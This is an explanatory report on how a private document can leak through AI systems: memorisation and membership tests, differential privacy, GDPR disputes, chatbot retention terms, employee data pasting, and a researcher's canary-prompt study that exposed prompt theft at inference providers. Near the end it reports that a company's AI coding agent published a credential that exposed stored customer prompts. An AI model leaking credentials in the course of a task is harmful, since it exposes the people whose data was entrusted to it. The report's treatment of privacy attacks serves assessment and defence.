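The most careful measurement comes from Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated the last stage of the original training of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, with a few documents swapped in. To choose these, they matched candidate documents by type, length and difficulty into 7,814 pairs, then picked one document from each pair at random to include in the training data. The developer's released model was a nearly ideal reference because it was trained on the same data in the same order, but without the inserted documents.

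For documents the model saw once, the test's AUC was 0.767. With one threshold for all types of text, the test caught 3.8% of members while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members. No outsider has such a close reference model, and without a reference model the best test caught at most 1.6% of members.

The practical value of a positive result also depends on what share of the tested documents are members. Suppose someone tests a million documents, of which 2,000 (0.2%) were in the training data. The test correctly flags about 76 of those and wrongly flags about 9,980 others, so a flagged document has less than a 1% chance of being a member. If half the documents had been members, that chance would be 79%. The patient cannot know which situation is closer to their own.

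Some types of text are easier to detect than others. With a separate threshold for each type, the test caught 52% of posts from the question site Stack Exchange, which are short and formulaic, but only 5.5% of scientific papers. Banaei and colleagues did not test medical letters. Detection of scientific papers rose with repetition, from 6% with one copy to 14% with two, 41% with four and 79% with eight, though these figures are rough because there were only about 100 pairs at each level above one copy. The evidence also faded as training went on, and documents inserted near the beginning kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end of the stage.

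Fine-tuning on medical text, which is closer to the clinic's situation, left somewhat more evidence in one experiment. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) includes tests on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on clinical notes. While wrongly flagging 1% of non-members, one test caught 12.2% of members and another caught 6.6%, so either would miss most of the patients.

Training on a large collection is easier to detect, because small effects add up. Banaei and colleagues calculate that, with the near-ideal reference, 13 matched pairs would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting that a model had trained on the collection, at the usual 5% significance level. With an earlier public version of the model as the reference, the number rises to 87. A publisher with thousands of articles could gather that many pairs, and perhaps a clinic could too, but a patient with one letter couldn't.

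### Why the test is weak evidence in court

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) raises a more basic objection. A person accusing a developer has to show that the test would rarely have given the same result if the model had never seen the text. Checking this directly would mean retraining the model without the text, which an outsider can't do for a commercial model. Testing newer texts instead doesn't solve the problem, because they differ from the old ones in other ways. Even an unpublished draft is an imperfect comparison, because other people may have quoted the published version in pages the model trained on.

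They describe sounder methods, such as extracting a long passage that could not plausibly have appeared by chance. Another is to plant a training canary. For example, a news site could add a random nine-digit number to each article before publishing it. If a model later ranks the true number among its k most probable candidates, the chance of a false accusation is at most

k ÷ number of possible candidates

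If the true number ranks first among a billion possible numbers, the probability of that happening by chance is one in a billion. The owner must have chosen the number at random before anyone collected the text, and must be able to get probabilities from the model. A clinic could in principle add such numbers, called canaries, to its letters, but a patient who learns about canaries only after their letter is online can't use this test.

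### Duplicates and filters

If victims can rarely detect a leak, it makes more sense to lower the chance that the model reveals anything. The easiest step is to remove duplicates from the training data, since repetition increases memorization, though the usual filters miss near copies. Deduplication does little to protect a short detail in a letter that appears only once. It also makes it harder to test whether a text was in the training data (membership inference), but that is worth accepting if fewer texts leak.

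A developer can also put an output filter between the model and the user. One kind looks for patterns such as phone numbers, and another compares each answer with the training data and blocks long matches. When the second kind finds a match, it could record which training document the answer matched, which ordinary logs don't show. Somebody would still have to open that document and realise whose data it contained.

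Filters have gaps. An exact-match filter may let through a sentence with a few changed words, and if it ignores short matches to avoid blocking common phrases, it will also ignore a phone number. A pattern filter can catch phone numbers but can't distinguish a patient's from a restaurant's. Someone who downloads an open model can run it without the filter.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy works on the training itself, by limiting how much any one record can affect the resulting model. Training involves random choices, so the same data can lead to many different models. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one record, and let S be any set of models that could result. A training method M is differentially private, with parameters ε and δ, if

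Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every such pair of datasets and every S. Epsilon (ε) limits how much more likely any outcome can become because of one record, so a smaller value gives stronger protection. Delta (δ) is a small extra allowance, roughly the probability that the limit fails. To meet the condition, the training program computes each example's adjustment to the parameters separately, shrinks any that is too large, and adds random noise to the total.

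For years, differential privacy was impractical for a language model's whole training. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues at Google, 2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter model that was then the largest open model trained with differential privacy from the start. The model's guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Since e² is about 7.4, no membership test that wrongly flags 1% of non-members can catch more than about 7.4% of members.

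That ceiling is higher than the 3.8% that Banaei and colleagues measured on a model with no such protection, because the ceiling covers every protected record, however unusual, and every test, including those not yet invented. The 3.8% is the average result of one test on one collection.

VaultGemma's guarantee is strong for a letter that appears once but much weaker for facts about a person that recur across the web. The record it protects is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a document or a person. A long document may run across several sequences, and the developers sampled some documents up to seven times. Repeated sequences count as separate records. If seven sequences all contain the patient's letter, the general theory allows the factor of 7.4 to grow to e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, which is no real limit.

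Sinha and colleagues also ran the usual fifty-token test on about a million samples of training data. They detected no memorization in VaultGemma, even when they allowed small differences, while every earlier Gemma model showed some. The cost in quality was large:

| Test (% correct) | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B, not private | GPT-2 1.5B, from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E, school science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
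| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible ending | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The developers estimate that private training gave them a model about as useful as an ordinary one from five years earlier. Applying differential privacy only during fine-tuning takes less computation, but it doesn't protect anything the model memorized before then.

Differentially private training can also make models state more falsehoods. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an older 6-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia articles, had it write articles on the same topics, and checked its claims. On recent AI topics, 37.7% of the claims were supported after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 33.8% after private training with ε = 16 and 31.6% with ε = 8. VaultGemma also stated more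 falsehoods than the ordinary Gemma models. The privately trained models filled gaps in what they had learned with false statements, rather than only leaving information out.

Some loss of this kind is hard to avoid, because training processes a rare fact and a private detail in the same way. An invented diagnosis is not a leak, but it could still harm the patient if a reader believed it.

### Does a model contain personal data?

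European law could in theory give the patient another way to find out. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask an organisation what personal data it holds about them and, in some cases, demand its deletion. They can make such requests about a model only if its parameters contain personal data.

Hamburg's data protection authority, the HmbBfDI, argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that language models don't store personal data. A model splits the name Mia Müller into four fragments, none of which contains information about a person, and its parameters record only how such fragments tend to go together. The authority accepted that researchers had extracted training data from some models. But under EU case law, data is personal only if someone can identify the person by lawful means and without disproportionate effort, and the authority doubted that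 extraction attacks meet that test. It also noted that plausible personal details in an answer may match the training data by coincidence, and that nobody can confirm a match without the training data, which developers rarely publish. On this view, people have rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not over the model.

The point about coincidence is sound, but it also means that a developer that keeps its training data secret makes it harder for anyone to show that the model contains their data. The argument from fragments is weaker. Single letters of the alphabet carry no information about a person either, and what matters is whether the model can put the fragments back together. The HmbBfDI answered a similar comparison, with encryption, by saying that no key can restore the full training data, but the patient is worried about just one letter in that data.

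In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the EU's national regulators, took a different position in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*. It concluded that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and that regulators must judge each model separately. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that anyone could extract training data about a person from it or obtain that data through queries, even by accident. Regulators must consider every method someone is reasonably likely to use, so a publicly downloadable model may need stronger evidence of anonymity than one that only a company's employees can access.

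The Hamburg authority seems to have abandoned its 2024 view. Pesch reports that its commissioner did so in May 2025, at a hearing in Cologne about Meta's plan to train on Facebook and Instagram posts. Pesch's account rests on two people who were there, one of them on the plaintiff's side, and the official minutes don't record what the commissioner said. The court let Meta go ahead. In July 2025, Germany's federal data protection commissioner, the BfDI (2025), said that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word.

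No court decision has settled whether a model contains the data it was trained on. The Munich court found that OpenAI's models contained the lyrics, even though they existed only as probability values spread across many parameters. It compared this to MP3 files, which are also simplified versions of a work, according to Simmons & Simmons. Their *Do LLMs actually store data?* suggests that the ruling could affect data protection law as well. In the same month, an English court decided in a case brought by Getty Images that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy. Its reasons, which Taylor Wessing (2025) quotes, included the lack of any evidence that the model had memorized a copyrighted work. The two courts disagreed partly because they had different evidence before them. Hacker (2026) treats the personal data question as parallel to the copyright one. Italy's regulator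 fined OpenAI €15 million, but a Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026 without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR, according to PPC Land (2026).

The EDPB's test fits the experiments better than Hamburg's original view, because models differ so much in what they reveal. The test is also demanding. The likelihood of a model revealing personal data must be insignificant for every person in the training data, but most published extraction rates are averages. Differential privacy comes closest to providing the evidence the test requires, though VaultGemma's guarantee covers sequences rather than people. If a model fails the test, the patient can ask the developer what it holds about them, but they would first need a reason to ask. The developer would then have to search its training data for the patient's name and test whether the model reproduces what the search finds.

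## What happens to a secret pasted into a chatbot?

In the second version of the clinic's story, a clerk pastes the patient's letter into a chatbot to get a summary. The chatbot's provider still has the letter after returning the summary. The kind of account the clerk used mostly determines how long the provider keeps the letter, who may read it and whether a future model trains on it.

### From the clerk's screen to the provider's servers

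The clerk's browser encrypts the letter and sends it to the provider. Encryption protects the letter from outsiders on the way, but the provider has to decrypt it because the model works on the text itself. The provider's software puts the letter into the model's context, and the model generates a summary. The provider then usually saves the whole exchange so the clerk can come back to it.

OpenAI stores such content on its own systems and those of its service providers, in the United States and around the world. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, ordinary chats stay there until the user deletes them or an employer's retention policy removes them. If the clerk uploaded the letter as a document, ChatGPT may have saved a separate copy in the account's file library, and deleting the chat does not delete that copy.

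ChatGPT can also save details from a chat as memories and add them to the context of later chats, so a detail from the letter could turn up in an unrelated conversation. Temporary chats create no memories and don't appear in the user's history, though OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety reasons.

### Who may read it

Most stored chats are probably never read by anyone but the user. OpenAI allows a limited number of authorised employees and contractors to open user content to investigate abuse or a security incident, to give support, to handle legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, to improve its models. It logs every access and asks users not to enter sensitive information they would not want reviewed or used.

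The access log could show whether anyone opened the chat that contains the letter, which is what the patient would need to find out. But OpenAI holds the log, and the patient doesn't know there is anything to ask about.

Software examines chats far more often than people do. Anthropic, for example, runs automated systems that flag chats for breaking its usage policy. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company keeps the text of a flagged chat for up to two years and its systems' scores for that chat for up to seven years. Nothing in the clerk's request would be grounds for a flag.

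### Whether a model trains on it

OpenAI may use prompts, answers and files from consumer accounts to improve its models, depending on the user's settings. By default, it does not use data for this purpose from its business, education and healthcare workspaces, or from its API, which other companies' software uses to send prompts to a model.

In 2025, Anthropic began requiring consumers to choose whether it may train on their chats, and extended storage to five years for those who agree (Anthropic, 2025). It keeps this training data in what it calls a de-identified format. Removing the link to the clerk's account would protect the clerk, but the patient's name would stay in the letter unless a filter found and removed it.

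If the letter enters the training data, it could leak through the first of the clinic's four routes. The model is unlikely to memorize the whole letter from one pasted copy, but it is more likely to memorize details that many employees paste.

Rating an answer can also extend the storage period. Anthropic keeps the data associated with a thumbs up or down for five years. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives the same period for business customers. A clerk who gives the summary a thumbs up may not realise that the rating also covers the patient's letter.

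### What deletion removes

When a user deletes a chat, OpenAI and Anthropic remove it from the visible history at once and from their storage systems within 30 days, with exceptions. OpenAI may keep a chat longer if the law or security requires it, or if the company has already separated the chat from the user's account. Deleting a chat at Anthropic keeps it out of future training but does not remove it from training runs already in progress or models already trained.

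Courts can also override a deletion policy. In 2025, a US court hearing the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted. For several months, many users who deleted a chat could not be sure it was erased. OpenAI told customers that the order did not change its training policies.

All of these controls belong to the clerk or the clinic, not to the patient.

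### Consumer and business accounts

The main terms in late 2026 were as follows.

| Account | Training on chats | Ordinary storage |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, consumer | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes the chat |
| OpenAI, business workspace | Not by default | Until the user or the employer's policy deletes it |
| Anthropic, consumer | If the user allows it | Until the user deletes the chat; up to five years in training data |
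| Anthropic, business chat | Not without permission | Until the user or the employer's policy deletes it |
| Anthropic, API | Not without permission | 30 days |

Google's 2025 terms, which may have changed since, similarly treated consumers and businesses differently. Google did not train on business customers' content without permission. On consumer accounts, it could keep for up to three years any chats that human reviewers had seen, even if the user deleted them.

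The strongest promise to business customers is zero data retention, under which the provider keeps no prompts or answers after processing them. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the arrangement applies mainly to software that sends prompts through the API. It does not cover the ordinary chat windows of Anthropic's team and enterprise products, which an office worker would normally use. Some API features also fall outside it. For example, Anthropic keeps data from batch jobs for 29 days and does not block customers with zero data retention from running them.

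Anthropic makes a further exception for its most capable models. Its *Covered Models* sets a minimum of 30 days' storage for the Fable and Mythos models, because some kinds of misuse become visible only across many requests. Eligible customers can temporarily use the Fable models with zero data retention for internal work. Anthropic is also introducing a system that lets customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. OpenAI has promised approved business customers zero data retention on its most capable models.

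If a provider never stores a prompt, an intruder can't steal it from the provider, but an investigator looking for a leak can't read it there either. Under its ordinary business terms, Anthropic offers employers a compliance service that records account activity for six years and, by default, keeps transcripts of work sessions on employees' own machines for the same period. The service does not capture those sessions when zero data retention applies. A clinic that discovers a mistake after eight months might therefore be able to reconstruct what a clerk sent under the ordinary terms, but under zero data retention it would need to have kept its own copy.

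For medical records, Anthropic recommends a different arrangement, designed for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. It relies on encryption, access controls and audit logs, and does not require immediate deletion. It covers the API but not consumer accounts, so it would not help if the clerk had signed in with a personal account.

### What pasting proves

News reports and surveys often use "leak" or "exposure" for three different events: data leaving the employer's control, someone reading it without authority, and someone being harmed because of it. The clerk's prompt proves only that the letter left the clinic's control.

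If the clerk used an account covered by the clinic's business contract, the provider has legal duties about what it may do with the letter, and the clinic can usually have it deleted. But if the clerk used a personal account, the clinic has no contract to enforce and may not know which account to ask the provider about.

Proving that someone read the letter would take the provider's access logs or evidence that an intruder had stolen the stored prompts. Harm is harder to prove, because a patient who loses a job offer or receives a threatening call can't easily connect it to a chat they never knew about. Few available statistics cover either the reading or the harm.

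### How often employees paste confidential data

In January 2026, the security company Zscaler, whose customers route their internet traffic through its systems for inspection, reported a 93% rise in the total volume of data those customers sent to AI applications, sensitive or not (Zscaler, 2026). The volume reached 18,033 terabytes in 2025, across about 9,000 organisations. In June, *Sensitive Enterprise Data Uploads to AI Models Double in a Year* (Palmer, 2026) misreported the figure as a rise in uploads of sensitive company data. Grammarly, a writing assistant that checks text as people type, received 3,615 terabytes of the total and ChatGPT received 2,021, so much of the growth may not have come from people pasting documents into chatbots.

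Zscaler's data loss prevention (DLP) software recorded 410 million rule violations involving ChatGPT in 2025, including attempts to share Social Security numbers, source code and medical records. Palmer reports that this was 99% more than the year before. Total AI activity among Zscaler's customers rose 83%, so greater use may explain most of the increase in violations.

A violation means some text matched a rule. The match may have been a false alarm, one document may have set off several rules, and the software may have blocked the upload. Zscaler also counted 115 billion ChatGPT transactions, or about one violation for every 280. A transaction is a technical request and not necessarily a prompt, so this ratio doesn't measure the share of prompts that contain secrets.

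Surveys of workers give much higher figures because they count people instead of requests. PagerDuty's *Shadow AI Report* (2026) found that 88% of office professionals had shared work-related information with public AI tools. Most of this information need not be secret. The most common kind was emails and other correspondence (43%), but 34% had shared customer data and 31% confidential company documents or strategies. The research firm Wakefield surveyed 1,250 people in the United States, Britain, Australia and Japan who worked outside IT and technology roles at companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue.

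That exclusion may explain why PagerDuty's results differ from Verizon's. Only 23% of PagerDuty's respondents had shared code or technical specifications, whereas Verizon found in its 2026 breach report that source code was the type of data users most often submitted to outside AI models. Software also recognises code more easily than a confidential plan written in ordinary prose, which could make code appear more common in Verizon's data.

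Among PagerDuty respondents who had ever used AI for work, 66% had used tools they believed company policy did not allow. Using AI tools at work without the employer's approval is called shadow AI. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026) quotes Verizon's finding that 67% of users reached AI services through non-corporate accounts on company devices. Because of such accounts, much of an employer's data may be stored under consumer terms even if the employer has paid for business terms.

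### Approved tools and breached companies

Sensitive data can be exposed even through AI tools that a company has approved. In a survey for the security company BlackFog, 47% of security decision-makers said their organisation had experienced sensitive data exposure through an AI tool. An approved tool was involved in 77% of those cases (Coker, 2026, *Half of Security Leaders Report Sensitive Data Exposure Through AI Tools*). The survey covered 400 people at companies with more than 500 employees, half in Britain and half in the United States (Mitchell, 2026, *BlackFog warns approved AI tools expose sensitive data*).

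The 77% doesn't show that approved tools are more dangerous, because employees may use them more, and employers have better records of them, so mistakes are more likely to be discovered. Among the remaining 53% of respondents, some organisations may have had an exposure that nobody detected. Only 48% of all respondents could provide any record of the types of data that had left through AI tools.

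IBM's annual study, described in *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026), samples organisations that already know they have had a breach. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, studied 602 of them for breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. The study's most widely quoted figure on shadow AI is 43%, up from 20% a year earlier, but accounts differ on what it counts. Kiteworks' *AI Governance Gaps Drive Record Breach Costs* (2026) calls it a share of breached organisations, while Cybersecurity Dive (2026) calls it a share of security incidents.

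IBM's wording from the previous year is the best guide to what the 43% means. That year's 20% referred to organisations that had suffered a breach "due to security incidents involving shadow AI", according to ITPro's *AI breaches aren’t just a scare story any more*. If IBM counted the same way in 2026, about 259 of the 602 organisations had such a breach. The 43% is not an estimate for all companies, because the sample included only those with a known breach. There is also little basis for a trend, because IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) was the first edition to study shadow AI.

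Kiteworks reports that 49% of the shadow AI incidents in the IBM study led to the loss or compromise of data, and 21% led to a regulatory fine. But these incidents may also include attacks on unapproved tools, so the percentages don't measure the chance that a pasted document causes harm.

Of these sponsors, Zscaler, BlackFog, Kiteworks and IBM sell data security products, and PagerDuty sells software for managing technical incidents. These companies have a commercial reason to choose broad definitions and alarming headlines, though their figures may still be accurate. Together, the figures are good evidence that people routinely paste work material into chatbots and that some of it is confidential, but they don't establish how often anyone misuses that material.

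### How employers find out

DLP software can run on a company network gateway that decrypts and examines outgoing traffic, in a browser extension that checks what an employee pastes, or in a program on the computer that watches file uploads. It looks for patterns such as card numbers, labels such as "confidential", or passages from documents the employer has registered as sensitive. When it finds a match, it can record the event, warn the employee or block the transfer.

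The patient's letter is difficult to detect by pattern matching because it contains a name, an address and a diagnosis in ordinary sentences. If it has no patient number, there may be nothing for a rule to match. Detection is harder still when a clerk describes the case in their own words, though someone in the same town may be able to recognise the patient from the description.

DLP may also miss the prompt entirely. Many office programs now have built-in AI features, which pass text from the document to the model inside a service that the employer already trusts. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What AI Risks Are Hiding in Your Apps?* warns that traditional DLP often cannot detect these queries. It gives the example of an organisation with 20 approved applications, each sending data to a different model under different privacy terms.

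Even when the software notices a secret, staff may never look at the alert. Zscaler's 410 million ChatGPT violations average about 125 a day for each of its 9,000 organisations. Large companies will account for far more than small ones, and automatic blocking deals with many of the alerts. But a security team can't investigate every alert as a possible leak, and the log entry for a single letter that passed with only a warning could easily go unread.

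Ordinary network monitoring can show that a computer connected to a chatbot and roughly how much it sent, but not whether the text was a confidential letter or a recipe. In the BlackFog survey, 62% of respondents could identify the users or departments sending data to AI tools, but only 48% had any record of what kinds of data were sent. An employer who can identify the senders but has no such record knows whom to ask, but not whose data is involved.

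Most of this monitoring doesn't cover personal devices, and some workers use them to hide their use of AI, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *'Intentionally hide using AI'*. The employer may then depend on a colleague's report or a confession.

Employers seem to discover a good deal of unauthorised AI use. Among the workers in PagerDuty's survey who had used forbidden tools, 53% had received informal feedback or guidance as a result and 48% had faced formal consequences, such as a warning. Shadow AI may therefore not be mostly invisible. However, catching someone using a forbidden chatbot is easier than finding out what they told it, and the prospect of a formal warning gives employees a reason not to disclose this.

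An audit can find what the daily alerts missed, but only as far back as the records go. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) notes that, across all the breaches in IBM's study, organisations took an average of 247 days to identify and contain a breach. A provider that deletes prompts after 30 days would have removed the evidence by then.

### Four cases that came to light

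In the best-known example, Samsung found in spring 2023 that engineers had put internal source code into ChatGPT. Bloomberg reported in May that the company had banned such tools on its devices and internal networks. Samsung explained in a memo to staff that data on outside servers is hard to retrieve and delete, and might reach other users. Bloomberg reported no evidence that a competitor had obtained the code.

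The other three cases involve public bodies. In October 2025, the New South Wales Reconstruction Authority in Australia announced that a former contractor had uploaded a spreadsheet to ChatGPT in March. The spreadsheet had more than 12,000 rows of information about people who had applied to a housing programme for flood victims, including contact details and some health information. The authority estimated that up to 3,000 people could be affected, and said it had no evidence that the data had become public.

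The Dutch city of Eindhoven announced in December 2025 that employees had uploaded many files containing personal data to public AI websites. Some of the files concerned young people in the care of social services. The city found the files by examining a 30-day period in September and October, reported the matter to the Dutch data protection authority, and asked OpenAI to delete them. The check did not cover earlier uploads.

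In January 2026, Politico reported that Madhu Gottumukkala, the acting head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, had uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. The documents were unclassified but marked for official use only. Gottumukkala had special permission to use the chatbot, which the Department of Homeland Security blocked for most other employees. Automated security alerts flagged the uploads, and officials reviewed whether they had caused any harm. CISA described the use as short-term and limited.

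| Case | How the employer noticed | Time from upload to public account |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | Not public | About one month |
| New South Wales | Not public | Nearly seven months |
| Eindhoven | Check of 30 days of uploads | Two to three months |
| CISA | Automated alerts | About six months |

Monitoring worked most clearly in the CISA case, where software flagged the uploads soon after they happened. Even then, the public learned of them only because officials spoke to a journalist. In the New South Wales and Eindhoven cases, the files described members of the public, who depended on the organisation that had lost control of their data to tell them. None of the four accounts established that an unauthorised person had read the material.

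Four cases are too few to show how quickly employers usually notice, and these are unusual because public bodies face reporters, elected councils and disclosure rules that many private companies don't. A private clinic that found the clerk's prompt in its logs might warn the clerk, delete the chat and tell no one outside the clinic.

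## Can prompts leak from the companies that process them?

In the third version of the clinic's story, the letter leaks from a company that received it in a prompt. The story involves only one provider, but a prompt often passes through several companies, and any of them can leak it.

### The chain behind an AI product

Suppose the clerk uses an app that summarises letters. The company behind the app may send the letter to a router rather than run a model itself. A router is a service that offers many companies' models through one account and forwards each request to a company that can answer it, often the cheapest. That company, the host, either runs the model on its own computers or resells access to a model running elsewhere. The summary returns by the same route.

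Each of these companies decrypts the prompt so that its software can read and route it (Faisal, 2026, *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*). Each can also keep logs, for example to fix faults or catch abuse.

The clerk sees only the first company, because the clerk has an account there and accepted its privacy policy. The summary looks the same whichever host produced it. The app's developer knows that requests go to the router but may not know where the router sends each one.

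Users usually learn that other companies process their prompts only when something goes wrong. Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* that in November 2026 the hosting company Fireworks AI disclosed its second security incident, which exposed some chats from Notion AI, the assistant in the note-taking app Notion. Many of the affected Notion users had probably never heard of Fireworks.

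### Two million fake secrets

Customers can't inspect the logs of companies further down the chain. HD Moore, chief research officer at the security company Dragos, led a team that tested those companies from the outside with canary tokens, which are fake credentials or unique web addresses that alert their owner when anyone uses them. A canary token can reveal that someone has read a particular prompt, whereas a training canary measures what a model has memorized.

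From July to November 2026, the team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. The prompts contained web addresses, passwords, references to private code repositories, and keys to accounts at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. The keys worked, but they opened empty accounts that recorded every attempt to use them. The team put each secret in only one prompt and sent that prompt once, to one provider. If anyone used a secret, Dragos could therefore look up the exact prompt, model, router and privacy setting, according to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026).

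Usually nobody reads login records. Here they were evidence of a leak, because nobody had a legitimate reason to log in to an empty account and the researchers knew where they had sent its key.

The team also mapped the routes that prompts took. Each request included a link to an image on Dragos's servers, so any system that fetched the image revealed its own address and the time. KBY Technologies reports that the team traced about 2,000 routes, and that several hundred of them included a system the team could not identify.

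### Thefts that the providers had missed

In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, Moore (2026) reported breaches at three providers. None of them knew about the theft until Dragos told them in November, about four months after the earliest breach began in mid-July.

The largest theft, in late October, involved a couple of hundred AWS keys, each sent in a single request to the same provider during a few short periods. The thief took every request the team sent in those periods, including some that the provider had rejected before any model processed them, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). Dragos infers that the thief was copying requests as they arrived, though no provider has confirmed this.

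The thief tried some keys within hours, searched the accounts for stored secrets and attempted to set up lasting access. Faisal reports that one key the team sent on 21 October was first used the next day and was still in use three weeks later. Dragos therefore had evidence of that theft within a day, while the provider did not know that anyone was taking its customers' prompts. One attacker seems to have broken into two of the providers, since secrets sent to both were used from the same rented server.

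The providers handled the planted prompts alongside real ones, and Dragos says the thieves almost certainly copied the real ones too. That inference is sound for the periods when every planted request was taken, because a thief copying everything would also have copied real customers' prompts. It does not show how many real prompts were copied or whose data they contained.

Dragos has not named the three providers. But on 21 November Together AI, a company that hosts models, announced that an outsider had downloaded samples of its customers' prompts, including five of the researchers' fake credentials. Together AI had collected the samples for testing, mostly on four days in June and July, and stored them in a private repository. Faisal's *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (2026) reports that an AI coding agent working on the company's public software then accidentally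 published a credential that opened the repository. TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples* reports that the outsider later tested secrets found in the samples. Together AI announced the leak nearly five months after customers had sent the earliest of these prompts.

### Sellers who read the prompts

Some prompts reached strangers without any break-in. Dragos found people on an online marketplace who offered access to models at the lowest prices and logged their customers' prompts. They appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One, in France, took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in with them.

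Prompts could reach the marketplace even if the customer hadn't chosen it. One of the keys that the person in France tested had gone through a router that was quietly forwarding some of its traffic there. The router's operator has since told Dragos that it stopped the forwarding. Until then, a developer could have read the router's terms carefully and still not known that a private individual was receiving the prompts.

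Dragos has not named the marketplace, and nothing in its findings connects it to OpenRouter, the best-known router in the affair.

### A lab that opened the links

From July to October, the Dragos team also tested a Chinese AI lab's models and found that the lab's systems had opened the web addresses in over half of the team's prompts. Among prompts marked for zero data retention or "no data collection", the share was about two-thirds. The same thing happened when the team sent prompts to US hosts that resell the lab's models, so the prompts, or at least the links in them, were reaching the lab.

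Dragos's post did not name the lab. According to The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), Reuters later reported that Dragos had identified MiniMax, a Chinese developer, as a company that exposed users' confidential data even when they had opted out of storage. On 24 November, MiniMax acknowledged very similar behaviour. It said its security monitoring had extracted web addresses from some forwarded requests, including zero-retention requests, stored them in logs and automatically opened some of them. MiniMax has turned the mechanism off on the routes it has confirmed and deleted the addresses from its security logs. It says it found no evidence that prompts or answers had been disclosed to third parties.

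Opening links to check for malicious sites is a common security practice, so MiniMax's explanation is plausible. But a link can itself be confidential. If the clinic keeps a letter at a private web address that anyone with the link can open, a program that visits the address also receives the letter.

People may have seen some of the links too. Twenty-four days after the team sent one prompt, somebody posted its link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Dragos had told the provider only the first eight characters of the link, and concluded from this that whoever posted it was reading a stored copy of the whole prompt. But the link could also have come from a log of extracted addresses, like the one MiniMax described, so the incident shows only that someone had kept the link for more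 than three weeks, not necessarily the rest of the prompt. The people who opened it may have been employees investigating Dragos's complaint.

Other companies in the chain then had to warn their own customers:

| Company | Part in the chain | What it told customers |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | Host | An outsider had downloaded prompt samples from June and July |
| MiniMax | Model developer | Its security monitoring had opened links in forwarded requests |
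| StreamLake | Offers MiniMax models | Because of a configuration error, third parties may have seen or kept requests sent to two MiniMax services before 22 October |
| Atlas Cloud | Resells MiniMax models | Customers should treat any secret they sent to three MiniMax models as exposed |

StreamLake's warning appears in *Der Preis war nie das Modell* (2026), a German blog post, and Atlas Cloud's appears in *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), an article on the news site anoni.net. Atlas Cloud advised customers to search their prompts and answers for passwords, keys and private links, and to cancel any they found. This doesn't help with leaked information that can't be cancelled, such as a patient's diagnosis.

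### OpenRouter's response

OpenRouter handles roughly 25 trillion tokens a day, according to *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026). On 22 November, three days after Moore's post, it announced that it had removed three providers and notified all customers who might be affected. It also withdrew its zero-data-retention label from 125 endpoints. An endpoint is a provider's entry point for a particular model, so one company can have many.

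Providers did not break their promises on all 125 endpoints. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) says that the company removed the label from some as a precaution and that the research showed no breach of its own systems. By 1 December, OpenRouter still had not named the three providers, and they may not be the three that Dragos found had been breached.

OpenRouter now plans to run similar tests continuously and to check whether hosts forward requests to other companies. It will require assurances and validation before it restores the label to an endpoint. It also keeps a public list of providers' incident notices, though not every affected provider has published a notice.

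The host warned its own customers, many of whom are developers building products for somebody else. For the patient to hear about a leak, the developer would have to pass the warning to the clinic, and the clinic would have to work out which letters it had sent through the host.

### What zero data retention can't prevent

In two of the three breaches, some of the stolen requests had been marked for zero data retention. The host may still have kept its promise not to retain them, because it must hold a prompt while the model processes it, and an intruder can copy it then. The large October theft, a separate breach, suggests that an intruder can act even earlier. If Dragos is right that the thief copied those requests as they arrived, no retention setting could have protected them.

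The setting still reduces what an intruder can steal, because a host that stores nothing exposes only the prompts that arrive while the intruder has access, rather than, say, a year of stored prompts. At the three providers Dragos described, that access could have lasted months.

*Der Preis war nie das Modell* describes the promise as one that the last company in the chain makes to the first, and that neither can easily verify. By default, OpenRouter may send prompts to hosts that store data. A customer who turns off training in the account settings avoids hosts that train on prompts, but not hosts that only store them. Separate settings exclude hosts that store data, or restrict requests to endpoints with the zero-retention label.

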